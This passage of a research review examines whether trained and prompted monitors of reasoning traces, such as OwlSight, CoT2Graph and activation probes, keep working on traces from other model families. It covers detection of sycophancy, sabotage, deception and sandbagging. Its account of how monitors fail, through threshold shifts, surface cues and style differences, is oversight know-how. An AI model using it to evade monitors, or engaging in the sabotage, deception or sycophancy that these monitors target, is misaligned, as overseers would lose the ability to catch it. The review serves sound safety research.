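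The mark may also survive later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests for it in the grammar of public models that other groups made by further training R1's students. It reports that the mark persists even in a lineage of diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

A model's family name is an unreliable guide to its reasoning style. Rawat and colleagues found preliminary signs that QwQ-32B, which ReasonOps counts as a Qwen model, had learned from R1. If so, testing an R1-trained monitor on QwQ-32B is a weaker test of transfer between families than it appears. Style can also vary widely within a family. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B writes "wait" 3.93 times per thousand tokens and the newer Qwen3.8-27B only 0.91 times, a larger gap than between Qwen3-8B and many models from other developers.

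### Judging the reasoning or recognising the model

Lee and colleagues predicted whether a trace was correct using the same decision trees and inputs they had used to identify models. They scored the predictions by within-problem AUC, which compares correct traces only with incorrect ones on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty don't affect the score. The trees scored 0.701, and so did a small neural network given only the sequence of moves. Counting "wait" openings scored 0.600, and asking the model that wrote the trace to judge it scored 0.512, barely above chance.

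This result has a possible flaw, which is that a classifier could score well by recognising the stronger models, without judging the reasoning at all. Lee and colleagues do not report this flaw, and it is inferred here from the design of their experiment. Every problem has traces from all 12 models, with up to five from each. Some models are better than others, and the same inputs are enough to identify which model wrote a trace about 80% of the time.

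A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose six strong models each solve a problem in four of their five attempts, and six weak ones each solve it in two of five. The 36 correct traces and 24 incorrect ones form 864 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. A classifier that scores every trace from a strong model 1 and every trace from a weak model 0 ranks 432 pairs correctly and 72 wrongly, and ties on 360. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 612/864, or 0.71, slightly above the published figure. The real models may well be closer in ability, and recognizing the model would then explain less of the published score.

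Testing on new problems doesn't remove the effect, because every model appears in both the training and the test data. Comparisons within a model also contribute little, because with five traces per problem from each of 12 models, only 4 of the 59 other traces on a problem come from the same model as any given trace.

The control is to compare a correct trace with an incorrect one only when the same model wrote both for the same problem. Lee and colleagues' collection already contains repeated attempts, so this would need no new traces. They could also report the score of a classifier given only the model's name.

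*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) shows how much such a control can change the results. The study asked five models whether some choice of true and false values could make a logical formula true. A program labelled each sentence of the traces by its role. The study then compared wrong traces with correct ones on the same formula, first across families and then within one model. The table gives the average for wrong traces minus the average for correct ones.

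| Feature | Llama3-8B wrong, Qwen3-14B correct | Both from Llama3-8B | OLMo2-13B wrong, Qwen3-14B correct | Both from OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that verify | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.07 |
| Share of sentences that backtrack | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Rate of returning to recent patterns | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.18 | −0.09 |
| Length in characters | −4,643 | +241 | −5,841 | −212 |

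When traces from all families are pooled, wrong traces tend to be shorter and more repetitive than correct ones and to contain more verification. Within one model, the difference in length nearly disappears, and wrong traces contain slightly less verification than correct ones (for Llama3-8B, that difference could be chance). A monitor trained on the pooled traces might therefore treat verification as a sign of error only because Llama and OLMo verify more than Qwen and make more mistakes. Backtracking, by contrast, is more common in wrong traces in every column.

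Self-correction is also associated with correct answers within a single model. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) first pooled traces from eight language models. Traces that expressed uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than the rest, and traces with self-correction were correct 12.4 points more often. They then took eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B alone. In its thinking mode, the difference for uncertainty fell to 0.6 points, while the difference for self-correction grew to 26.7. This second comparison controls for question difficulty as well as model identity, so either could explain the change. GPT-4o, which labeled the traces, also had access to the right answer, which may have influenced its labels.

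*TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of the arguments in a trace and reports that these scores correlate with accuracy at above 0.78 within each of seven models, so differences between models can't explain the correlation. But the correlation is between average scores and average accuracy on whole benchmarks, so the score may reflect how hard a benchmark is for the model rather than which of two traces is right. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) fits a correctness predictor to 500 traces pooled from five models, so, as with ReasonOps, differences between models could explain the result.

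Passing the within-model control would only show that the ReasonOps predictor can judge the reasoning of models it was trained on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that transfer across models is limited, because how often each move appears depends partly on the model, but they give no figure. To measure transfer, they would have to leave a whole model family out of training and then score the predictor on pairs of traces from the same model in that family. A classifier's ability to recognise Kimi's traces easily is not evidence that a monitor trained without them would misjudge them.

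## Experiments that train a monitor on some models and test it on others

A direct test of transfer runs a trained monitor on traces from a generator that contributed nothing to its training. A second monitor, trained on the new generator's traces and scored on the same test set, provides a better baseline than the first monitor's score on familiar generators. The new traces may be harder to judge, but both monitors face the same traces, so any gap between their scores comes from the training data.

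Yan and colleagues compared OwlSight's results on new generators with its results on DeepSeek traces and with the results of prompted monitors. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate monitor for each of three generators and tested every monitor on all three. But these monitors predict whether the final answer is right rather than whether the model misbehaved.

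### How OwlSight learned to judge traces

Each OwlSight question comes with a written criterion that states when the behaviour counts as present and when it doesn't. In one training trace, for example, the model finds the hundreds digit of 2011^2011 by using Euler's theorem to reduce the exponent. Yan and colleagues paired that trace with a criterion about Euler's theorem, which it meets, and one about the binomial expansion, which it doesn't.

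Such pairs limit how far the monitor can rely on style, because the trace is identical in both questions and the monitor can't use its phrasing to tell the two answers apart. The training data also include near misses, such as traces in which the model sees a hint at an answer but doesn't follow it. The instruction-following data do less to limit reliance on style. Each of the 1,000 training traces for that task comes with one specific and one broad question, which normally have the same answer, so a stylistic habit that happened to go with that answer could help the monitor during training.

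The source of the labels depends on the concern. For skill use (whether the model correctly applied a named skill, such as a guide to a piece of software), sabotage and deception, the labels come from reading the trace. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually did this and had to cite the lines that supported its verdict, and people or another language model reviewed selected cases. For sycophancy, the label depends on whether a hint in the prompt changed the generator's answer. For instruction following, a program checked the generator's final response against every instruction in the prompt. OwlSight is not given that response, so it must predict from the trace whether the generator will comply.

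Training added about 21 million parameters to the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, and left the original 4 billion unchanged. OwlSight therefore keeps much of the base model's general ability to read prose, which may help it with traces from unfamiliar models. Training took under ten hours on two GPUs, so collecting and labelling the traces takes more effort than the computing when refitting such a monitor.

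Inputs longer than about 33,000 tokens are too long for the monitor to process at once, so OwlSight splits the trace into overlapping windows, scores each window together with the task and the criterion, and averages the two highest scores. Each label applies to the whole trace, so nobody has to mark where the evidence is.

At a fixed threshold, this rule could itself cause more false alarms on a new generator if that generator writes longer traces. Suppose each window of a harmless trace has a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 by chance and otherwise scores 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. A trace that fits in one window causes a false alarm 10% of the time. A trace that fills six windows does so 47% of the time, because one high-scoring window is enough to lift the average to 0.5. The effect is probably small in the tests described next, since only 30 of the 492 reasoning-method questions in the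 standard benchmark needed windows.

### OwlSight on traces from Kimi and GLM

Yan and colleagues kept OwlSight's criteria and threshold fixed when they moved to traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The training traces all came from DeepSeek models, so no relative of either generator was among their sources. (Either developer may have trained on DeepSeek's output, as others have. In that case the styles would be closer than the names suggest.)

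The table gives G-mean² × 100 for monitors given specific criteria. Each cell lists results on traces from DeepSeek models, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, in that order. The standard benchmark for these four concerns uses the DeepSeek traces. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are prompted monitors that received the same criteria.

| Concern | OwlSight | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
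| Reasoning method | 65.5 / 62.9 / 64.1 | 53.8 / 40.8 / 35.8 | 30.8 / 40.1 / 48.8 |
| Skill use | 75.9 / 82.1 / 76.0 | 60.5 / 17.7 / 22.0 | 27.9 / 17.4 / 22.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 / 86.1 / 75.5 | 35.9 / 4.8 / 20.7 | 29.1 / 77.8 / 82.7 |
| Instruction following | 38.8 / 38.1 / 15.4 | 19.1 / 29.4 / 35.8 | 28.8 / 19.0 / 19.6 |

OwlSight shows no consistent loss on the first three concerns. The score for skill use rose by six points on Kimi's traces and stayed level on GLM's. The sycophancy score on GLM's traces fell by three points with specific criteria but rose by nine with broad ones, from 78.5 to 87.8. The score for reasoning method, which asks whether a trace uses a named method, fell by one to three points with specific criteria and by up to seven with broad ones. These differences are inexact because the standard score averages two sets of questions, while the transfer score pools them.

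The prompted monitors' results are a reason to treat all these comparisons with caution. Neither monitor was trained on DeepSeek traces for this task, so a new generator can't create a mismatch with such training. Yet GPT-5.6-Luna's score for skill use dropped from 60.5 to about 20, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for sycophancy rose from 29.1 to about 80. Changes this large suggest that the tests differ in difficulty. Yan and colleagues say they changed only the generator, but they don't report how many traces the new tests contain, how many fit the criterion, or whether the questions match those in the standard benchmark one for one.

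Even if the questions were identical, the tests could differ in difficulty, because sycophancy is easier to detect when a generator follows a hint openly than when it adds a long justification. So without a monitor trained on Kimi's traces for comparison, there is no way to know whether 82.1 on skill use is close to the best possible score or ten points short of it.

OwlSight beat both prompted monitors in 13 of the 16 comparisons, counting specific and broad criteria separately. This helps someone choose between these monitors for a new generator, but it is weak evidence that OwlSight transfers well, because a monitor can perform much worse on a new generator and still beat a weak alternative. The transfer test did not include Qwen3.8-Flash or Grok-4.6, the two prompted monitors with the best averages on the standard benchmark with specific criteria.

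The test also covers only four of OwlSight's eleven concerns, and Yan and colleagues class only one of those four, sycophancy, as a safety concern. The test therefore doesn't show how well OwlSight would detect sabotage, deception or reward hacking in traces from Kimi and GLM, though these are among the behaviors developers most want a monitor to catch.

### Why instruction following failed on one generator

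Instruction following is the exception. OwlSight scored 38.8 on DeepSeek's traces and 38.1 on Kimi's, but only 15.4 on GLM's, where a coin flip would have scored 25. Broad criteria scored nearly the same on GLM's traces, at 15.6.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 23-point drop in instruction following on the GLM test. OwlSight's scores do vary with the details of its training. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt it on two other base models, its reward-hacking score on the standard benchmark rose from 18.0 to 35.7 on one and 40.5 on the other. But its instruction-following score hardly changed, at 40.4 and 38.1. The 23-point drop is far larger than that variation, although the size of the GLM test is unknown.

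GLM's traces contained enough evidence for a general-purpose model to beat guessing, but OwlSight failed to use it. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 35.8 on the same traces. This score is the product of the true-positive and true-negative rates, expressed as a percentage. The average of two rates can't be lower than the square root of their product, so GPT-5.6-Luna's average was at least about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

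Concept shift could explain the failure, because the label depends on the final response and not only on the trace. For example, after a trace that reads, "I need exactly four bullet points and no commas," a weak generator may still use a comma, while a stronger one would succeed. OwlSight's training questions on this concern all used an 8-billion-parameter generator, and only 27% had the answer "complied". If OwlSight learned to expect failure after ordinary plans, it would misjudge a generator that usually carries them out. This kind of error is less likely for skill use and reasoning method, because the trace alone determines the answer. However, the Kimi results count against this explanation, because the monitor had to make the same kind of forecast there and its score with specific criteria barely changed.

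The problem may also be just a badly placed threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and OwlSight's true-positive and true-negative rates are equal on DeepSeek traces. With a G-mean² of 0.388, both rates are 62%. If all of GLM's traces scored 1.3 standard deviations higher, the true-positive rate would rise to 95% and the true-negative rate would fall to 16%, for a G-mean² of about 0.15. The AUC would stay at about 0.67, and a new threshold would restore the old score. Yan and colleagues give no AUC for the transfer test, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. In their discussion, they say the other three concerns transfer best, but they don't explain the result for this one.

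### A monitor that never sees the words

If monitors fail because families phrase things differently, one remedy is to hide the phrasing. CoT2Graph, the method of Banfi and colleagues, comes close to doing so. It works in four stages:

1. A program splits the trace into steps at markers such as "therefore" and "wait", and joins very short pieces to their neighbours.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, reads the steps in pairs. It decides how the earlier step bears on the later one, for instance as a premise, as background or as a repetition, and how strongly.
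3. The program merges steps that repeat each other, which leaves a network of steps and links.
4. A neural network with fewer than 15,000 parameters predicts from this structure whether the final answer is right. Its input includes each step's position, the number of links running into and out of it, and the type and strength of those links, but none of the words.

A generator's writing style can still influence the monitor through the early stages. The language model that labels the links reads the text, so its labels may depend on how a generator writes. Banfi and colleagues also drew up a separate list of markers for each generator, partly by inspecting its traces, so they had adapted the splitting to every generator before they tested transfer. Someone applying the method to a new family would probably have to do the same.

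Three models generated reasoning traces by answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek trained two of them, DS-Qw7B (7 billion parameters) and DS-Qw14B (14 billion), on R1's reasoning. The third, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, was trained with reinforcement learning. When trained and tested on DS-Qw7B's traces, CoT2Graph predicted whether an answer was correct with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a rule that uses only trace length.

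Ignoring the words didn't reduce accuracy on familiar traces. When Banfi and colleagues added a numerical summary of each step's text, accuracy fell to 64.8%, perhaps because the monitor had fewer than 450 training traces, too few for so many extra inputs. They report no transfer results for that version, so the study doesn't show whether ignoring the words makes a monitor transfer better.

The transfer test switches from accuracy to macro F1 because some generators answer correctly more often than others. The F1 for a class combines the share of traces the monitor assigns to the class that belong there and the share of the class's traces that the monitor finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong ones. Flipping a coin scores about 50 if right and wrong answers are equally common, and slightly less if they aren't.

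| Monitor trained on | Tested on DS-Qw7B | Tested on DS-Qw14B | Tested on MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qw7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| DS-Qw14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test traces all come from one model and only the training data changes. On DS-Qw7B's traces, a monitor trained on the unrelated MiMo scored 1.3 points lower than one trained on DS-Qw7B itself, while a monitor trained on the larger sibling, DS-Qw14B, scored 4.7 points lower. The order reversed on DS-Qw14B's traces, where the monitor trained on DS-Qw7B scored 1.6 points lower than one trained on DS-Qw14B itself, and the monitor trained on MiMo scored 4.1 points lower. On MiMo's traces, the monitors trained on DS-Qw7B and DS-Qw14B scored 1.5 and 5.7 points lower, respectively, than one trained on MiMo itself.

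The average loss is 3.15 points both between the two DeepSeek models and between either of them and MiMo. In this experiment, training on a model from the same family was therefore no better on average than training on one from a different family. Monitors transferred well between the two 7-billion-parameter models, which come from different developers, so size may have mattered as much as family.

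Monitors transfer about equally well in both directions between MiMo and DS-Qw7B. Compared with a monitor trained on the test generator, a monitor trained on the other model loses 1.3 points in one direction and 1.5 in the other. Banfi and colleagues call the transfer notably asymmetric, because a monitor trained on MiMo scores 60.7 on DS-Qw7B, while the reverse scores 50.0. They argue that reinforcement learning produces traces with a richer structure, which includes the patterns found in distilled models' traces, so a monitor trained on MiMo can handle both. But the two scores come from different test sets, and MiMo's traces are harder for every monitor, including the one trained on them, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that transfer is asymmetric.

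The paper's text also misquotes one entry in the table. It gives 57.8 for a monitor trained on DS-Qw7B and tested on DS-Qw14B, but the table has 56.6. The 57.8 in the table is the score of a rival method, LCoT2Tree, trained on DS-Qw14B and tested on DS-Qw7B. The mistake slightly affects the argument, because the paper then suggests why transfer works better from the smaller model to the larger one than the reverse. With the correct figure, transfer from the smaller model is slightly worse in absolute terms, at 56.6 against 57.3.

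None of these differences is large compared with the likely noise. The transfer table has no margins of error, but in the accuracy tests on DS-Qw7B, results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across random splits of the data, each with only 100 test traces. Results for LCoT2Tree, which turns a trace into a tree instead of a network, also suggest noise. In two of its six transfer tests, the monitor trained on a different generator did better than the one trained on the test generator, once by 3.7 points.

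The losses are hard to interpret because the scores are low. A four-point loss is small relative to a score of 60 but large relative to the monitor's margin over chance. On DS-Qw7B's traces, the monitor trained on that model scored about 12 points above chance, and the one trained on its larger sibling scored 4.7 points lower. On DS-Qw14B's traces, the margin was about 8 points, and the monitor trained on MiMo lost half of it. On MiMo's traces, even the monitor trained on MiMo scored 51.5, which is about chance, so there was almost no margin to lose.

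### Ready-made scorers on new generators

A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness. Developers mostly use these scores to train other models or to choose among several answers, but process reward models are in effect error monitors, and people often apply them to models whose outputs they weren't trained on. Banfi and colleagues tested one, Mistral-7B-PRM, on DS-Qw7B's traces. The method they cite for it dates from 2024, before DeepSeek released DS-Qw7B.

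DS-Qw7B wrote five solutions to each question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the scorer picked the one most likely to be right. Picking at random gave 43.2% correct answers, and perfect picking would have given 68.3%. The process reward model reached 47.1%, about a sixth of the possible improvement over random picking. A reward model that scores only the whole solution reached 50.8%, and CoT2Graph reached 54.5%.

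CoT2Graph was trained on DS-Qw7B's own traces, so the result is consistent with the idea that a scorer does better on a familiar generator. It doesn't establish that, because the scorers also differ in their inputs and in what they learned to predict. The process reward model also comes from work on mathematics, while MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects. The comparison lacks a control in which the same process reward model is trained on DS-Qw7B's solutions to the same kind of question.

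Trained safety detectors have a similar problem. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. One of their predictors was a harmfulness classifier that comes with StrongReject, the benchmark that supplied the requests. Its makers trained it to judge responses, and Chan and colleagues applied it unchanged to every model's reasoning traces. The table compares its F1 scores for the safe class with those of a probe and a prompted monitor (GPT-4.1-nano).

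| Generator | Guessing | StrongReject classifier | GPT-4.1-nano | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.2 | 37.7 | 58.0 |

The classifier's F1 ranges from 44.0 to 66.2, but uneven transfer isn't needed to explain that spread. F1 depends on how common the safe class is, which differs a great deal between these models. The guessing score is roughly the share of safe responses. A classifier that recognised 70% of safe responses and mistook 20% of unsafe ones for safe, whichever model wrote them, would have an F1 of 48 if 14% of responses were safe, as with s1.1-14B, and 72 if 44.8% were, as with s1.1-32B. That range is wider than the one in the table, even though the classifier is equally reliable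 on both models.

The generators are also less varied than their names imply, because all five learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek's R1. The s1.1 models learned from 1,000 examples and the R1-Distill models from 800,000.

### Probes fitted afresh for each model

The probe in the last column is the study's main subject. Chan and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning, compressed them to 50 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict from those numbers whether the response would be safe. The probe had the highest F1 on all five models, and Chan and colleagues write that their findings generalize across model sizes and families.

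The method generalizes across the models in the table, but the researchers fitted the compression and the regression separately for each model, using its own activations and its own dataset of roughly 10,000 partial traces. They never tested a probe trained on one model on another, so this is not a test of transfer.

Even the instructions for using a probe may not carry over between models. Chan and colleagues also applied probes before the model had finished reasoning. For the s1.1 models, F1 rose steadily as the probe saw more of the reasoning, but for the R1-Distill models it levelled off. A rule such as "trust the verdict once half the trace is written" would therefore work differently for the two groups.

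Transfer may matter less for probes, because a developer who can collect 100 labelled traces from a new model may be able to fit a new probe instead of reusing the old one. The probe for s1.1-7B worked reasonably well with only 50 labelled examples, and with 100 it beat both GPT-4.1 and human readers. Labelled examples of refusals are unusually easy to collect, though, because a benchmark supplies the harmful requests and an automatic judge supplies the labels. Traces of sabotage or deception are much harder to collect.

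The same study shows how labelled examples can mislead human readers. Seven graduate students judged 60 traces. Those who had first studied 100 labelled traces scored an average F1 of 0.52, and those who had seen none scored 0.57. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much. But in interviews afterwards, annotators said they had relied on the length of the trace or on keywords such as "illegal", and had found that neither consistently matched the outcome. Chan and colleagues concluded that the annotators had overfitted to surface cues. A trained monitor can also overfit to such cues, which are among those most likely to change when a different model generates the traces.

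### Classifiers that tell thinking from visible output

The clearest report of poor transfer between families concerns a different task, telling a model's thinking from reasoning that a prompt draws out in its visible reply. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares the two across six models. The two kinds of text differ in a few recurring features, including how much the model talks to itself, plans its reply, checks its work, backtracks and signposts its structure. For some models, one or two of these features are enough to distinguish them more than 90% of the time.

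Classifiers trained on the other models' text transferred poorly to Claude models. These classifiers judge where a passage comes from, not whether the model misbehaved, so their failure is not a failure of a safety monitor. It shows that a stylistic cue can be very reliable for several families and much less so for another. A monitor for deception would share the problem only if it leaned on the same features. (As in ReasonOps, some of the Claude text may also have been summaries.)

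Outsiders who can't obtain a model's thinking might train a monitor on its visible reasoning instead, and use models with open traces to learn how thinking differs from visible reasoning. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* reports that this difference is specific to the model family, so a correction learned on open models may not work for Claude. The difference also grows on harder problems and when the reasoning changes the final answer, which is when reading the reasoning is most useful.

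## Experiments on whether monitors read wording or meaning

Switching to a new generator changes the wording, the content and the rate of misbehaviour at once, so a drop in a monitor's score could come from any of them. Other experiments change fewer things. Some keep the generator and change the subject, some keep the trace and change the question, and some run a keyword search and a language model over the same traces.

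### Nine tasks with labels from repeated runs

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks on which reading a trace often isn't enough. They tried eight methods on most of the tasks. Four used GPT-5.2 as a monitor, prompted to give either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100, with or without a few labelled examples. The other four needed training: a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word counts, and three kinds of probe.

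Most of the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. In one task, the monitor gets part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and must predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. A single run would make a poor label, because the model picks its words partly at random and might have gone on for longer. Ivanova and colleagues therefore had the model continue from the same point 50 times. The label is "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the runs, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded all other cases. (The training data had cheaper labels, based on where the original trace ended.)

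The sycophancy task worked in a similar way. The model judged whether the writers of Reddit anecdotes were in the wrong, 50 times without the user's opinion and 50 times with it. Traces that agreed with the user counted as sycophantic if the opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points and the model had seldom given the user's answer without it.

Nearly every task has a shifted version, in which the training and test data come from different subjects.

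| Task | What changes in the shifted version |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Training data: other subjects instead of maths puzzles |
| Will the model give up and delete itself? | Training data: other subjects instead of maths and logic puzzles |
| Will the trace raise or lower the confidence the model reports afterwards? | Test data: maths puzzles instead of ethical dilemmas |
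| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | Test data: sarcasm instead of moral anecdotes |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | Test data: everyday physical problems |
| Is this an answer the model rarely gives? | Test data: everyday physical problems instead of mostly moral dilemmas |
| Is the trace longer or shorter than usual for this prompt? | Test data: chemistry instead of maths puzzles |
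| How settled is the answer partway through? | Test data: medicine, logic, reading and others instead of mostly graduate-level science |
| Which sentences should a shortened trace keep? | Nothing: the results pool several kinds of question |

The generator stays the same within each task. Gemma 3 27B wrote the text for the self-deletion task, and a Qwen model wrote the traces for the others. Ivanova and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other models.

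Other methods did better than prompted language models on six of the nine tasks. The comparison favours the other methods, as the post acknowledges, because they learned from hundreds or thousands of examples per task (46,160 for predicting when reasoning will stop), while GPT-5.2 received at most a handful.

### Too many yeses, and a shortcut through length

On the stopping task, all three probes had an AUC above 0.90 under shift, while every version of GPT-5.2 had a lower G-mean² than a coin flip. The two versions that gave scores labeled 93% of cases positive, though the true rate was 50%, and the yes-or-no versions labeled almost every case positive. If 50 of 100 cases are positive and a monitor labels 93 positive, it must wrongly flag at least 43 of the 50 negatives. Its true-negative rate, and therefore its G-mean², is at most 0.14.

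New wording can't explain the rise under shift, because the test cases were the same in both conditions. The version without examples also received the same prompt. Only its threshold differed, because Ivanova and colleagues had chosen it on chemistry questions instead of maths puzzles. That change alone raised its share of yeses from 76% to 93%. A better threshold wouldn't have made it accurate, since its AUC was only about 0.6 even with the maths puzzles. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one may do better.

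A classifier could do fairly well on this task by measuring only length, because traces that are about to end are longer on average than those that aren't. For example, if 80% of the long traces and 20% of the short ones were about to end, a classifier that labelled every long trace "about to stop" and every short one "not about to stop" would be right 80% of the time.

To block this, Ivanova and colleagues sorted the validation and test cases into 500-token ranges of length and balanced the yes and no cases within each, so that knowing the range wouldn't help a classifier predict the label. They also balanced the cases for each prompt, so that recognising a prompt wouldn't help either. The controls apply to the validation and test sets, so a classifier could still learn the shortcut in training, but it would gain almost nothing from it in the test.

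Controlling for length is harder when the label depends almost entirely on length, as in the task of spotting unusually long traces. For that task, the researchers paired traces with similar word counts from different prompts, one long for its prompt and the other short for its prompt. A trace of 1,500 words, for example, might be long for an easy puzzle and short for a hard one. After the pairing, the two groups differed in length by about 2.4% on average.

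### When counting words is enough

A TF-IDF classifier can't follow an argument, so its performance comes from wording. Yet on the sycophancy task, its score dropped the least when the subject changed from moral anecdotes to sarcasm. The probes and prompted monitors fell to about chance, although on the anecdotes a linear probe had scored 0.81 and the best version of GPT-5.2 had scored 0.83.

One possible reason is that the model tends to be undecided in sycophantic traces. Ivanova and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, made it answer, and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options. A baseline that used only this measure of indecision had an AUC of 0.83 under shift, about as good as their best methods. If traces with more indecision contain more words like "torn" and "maybe", a word counter could detect them whether the subject is sarcasm or a family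 quarrel. This is a guess, because the post doesn't list the words the classifier relied on.

A method can be stable under shift and still perform no better than chance. On the task of spotting rare answers, TF-IDF was the most stable method, keeping 98% of its score under shift. But its score was 0.246 before the shift and 0.241 after, both slightly below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip.

On other tasks the words stopped working. When the task was to tell whether a professor's opinion had swayed the answer, TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40 on everyday physical problems. The version of GPT-5.2 without examples fell further, from 0.77 to 0.46, even though it can read for meaning. An attention probe, which weighs activations from the whole trace, did best, at 0.67. (The shifted test had only 20 questions, so these figures are rough.)

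A monitor that relies only on surface cues can therefore still transfer, as long as the same cues go with the same labels in the new data. A wrong threshold can also make a monitor fail even if it responds to the argument itself. Ivanova and colleagues think thresholds explain much of the collapse on sarcasm, where AUC held up better than G-mean². On the task about reported confidence, the attention probe's G-mean² fell almost to zero while its AUC was still 0.6.

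A cue that works across subjects in one model's traces may still fail on another model's. Qwen's wording probably stays much the same between moral anecdotes and sarcasm, but Kimi's wording is different. For example, "I'm a bit torn" might accompany sycophancy in Qwen's traces on every subject but be a routine opening in another model's. Ivanova and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could test this by collecting traces from a second model on the same tasks and running the existing classifiers on them.

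### Changing the question but not the trace

Yan and colleagues ran a different experiment on OwlSight, the small trained monitor that judges a trace against a written criterion. They gave it the same trace twice, once with a criterion that the trace met and once with one that it didn't. A monitor that ignored the criterion would give the trace the same score both times.

| Concern | Pairs | Mean score, irrelevant criterion | Mean score, relevant criterion | Pairs ranked correctly |
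|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning method | 266 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Sycophancy | 200 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 97% |
| Skill use | 89 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 200 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 95% |
| Sabotage | 218 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 99% |

The relevant criterion scored higher than the irrelevant one in 94–100% of pairs, so OwlSight clearly uses the criterion. But a monitor could pass this test with little understanding of the trace. For skill use, the irrelevant criterion named a skill that the trace didn't use, so searching the trace for the skill's name might have worked nearly as well. For sycophancy, the irrelevant criterion named a different answer or opinion from the one the model had been pushed towards, so matching the names would often be enough there too.

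The sabotage scores are more worrying because irrelevant criteria, which described some other act of sabotage, still scored 0.83 on average. At least about two thirds of them must therefore have scored above 0.5. A pair counts as correctly ranked even if the scores are 0.99 and 0.98, so a monitor with a fixed threshold can raise false alarms on many pairs even though 99% are ranked correctly. Comparing scores across different traces instead of within pairs gives an AUC of only 0.83 for sabotage.

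OwlSight seems to respond mainly to whether the trace contains sabotage, and only slightly to which kind the criterion describes. That may not matter to a developer who wants to detect any kind of sabotage. But the high scores could also come from prose that sounds like a saboteur's, and the test includes no harmless traces in the same style to separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to sandbagging, where scores on irrelevant criteria averaged 0.41.

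Yan and colleagues also reworded the criteria, changing "Whether" to "Assess whether" and "Applied when" to "Applied if". The share of correctly ranked pairs changed by at most three percentage points, which is unsurprising for such small edits. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) likewise reports that its trained monitors performed equally well with a paraphrased prompt, and with "yes" or "no" as the answers instead of 1 or 0. These checks show that a developer needn't worry much about how to phrase the instructions. Neither check varied the phrasing of the trace, which changes with a new generator.

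### Keyword searches and judges on the same traces

If wording reliably indicated meaning, a keyword search and a language model should agree about the same traces, whichever model wrote them. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) used both to study whether changes of mind help models reach the right answer. They first searched the traces for cues such as "wait" or "hold on" and treated any trace without one as having no change of mind. GPT-4o then read the remaining traces and judged whether the model had really dropped an idea or switched method. On mathematics problems, its judgments agreed well with those of the majority of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

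The table gives the results of this combined detector.

| Generator | Task | Traces with a change of mind | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
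| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

On mathematics, every model was less accurate in traces with a change of mind. Crosswords are an exception, but the difference there could be due to chance once the comparison controls for the clue being solved. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 needs caution, because the paper elsewhere gives the model's rate on the same problems as 0.25% or less.

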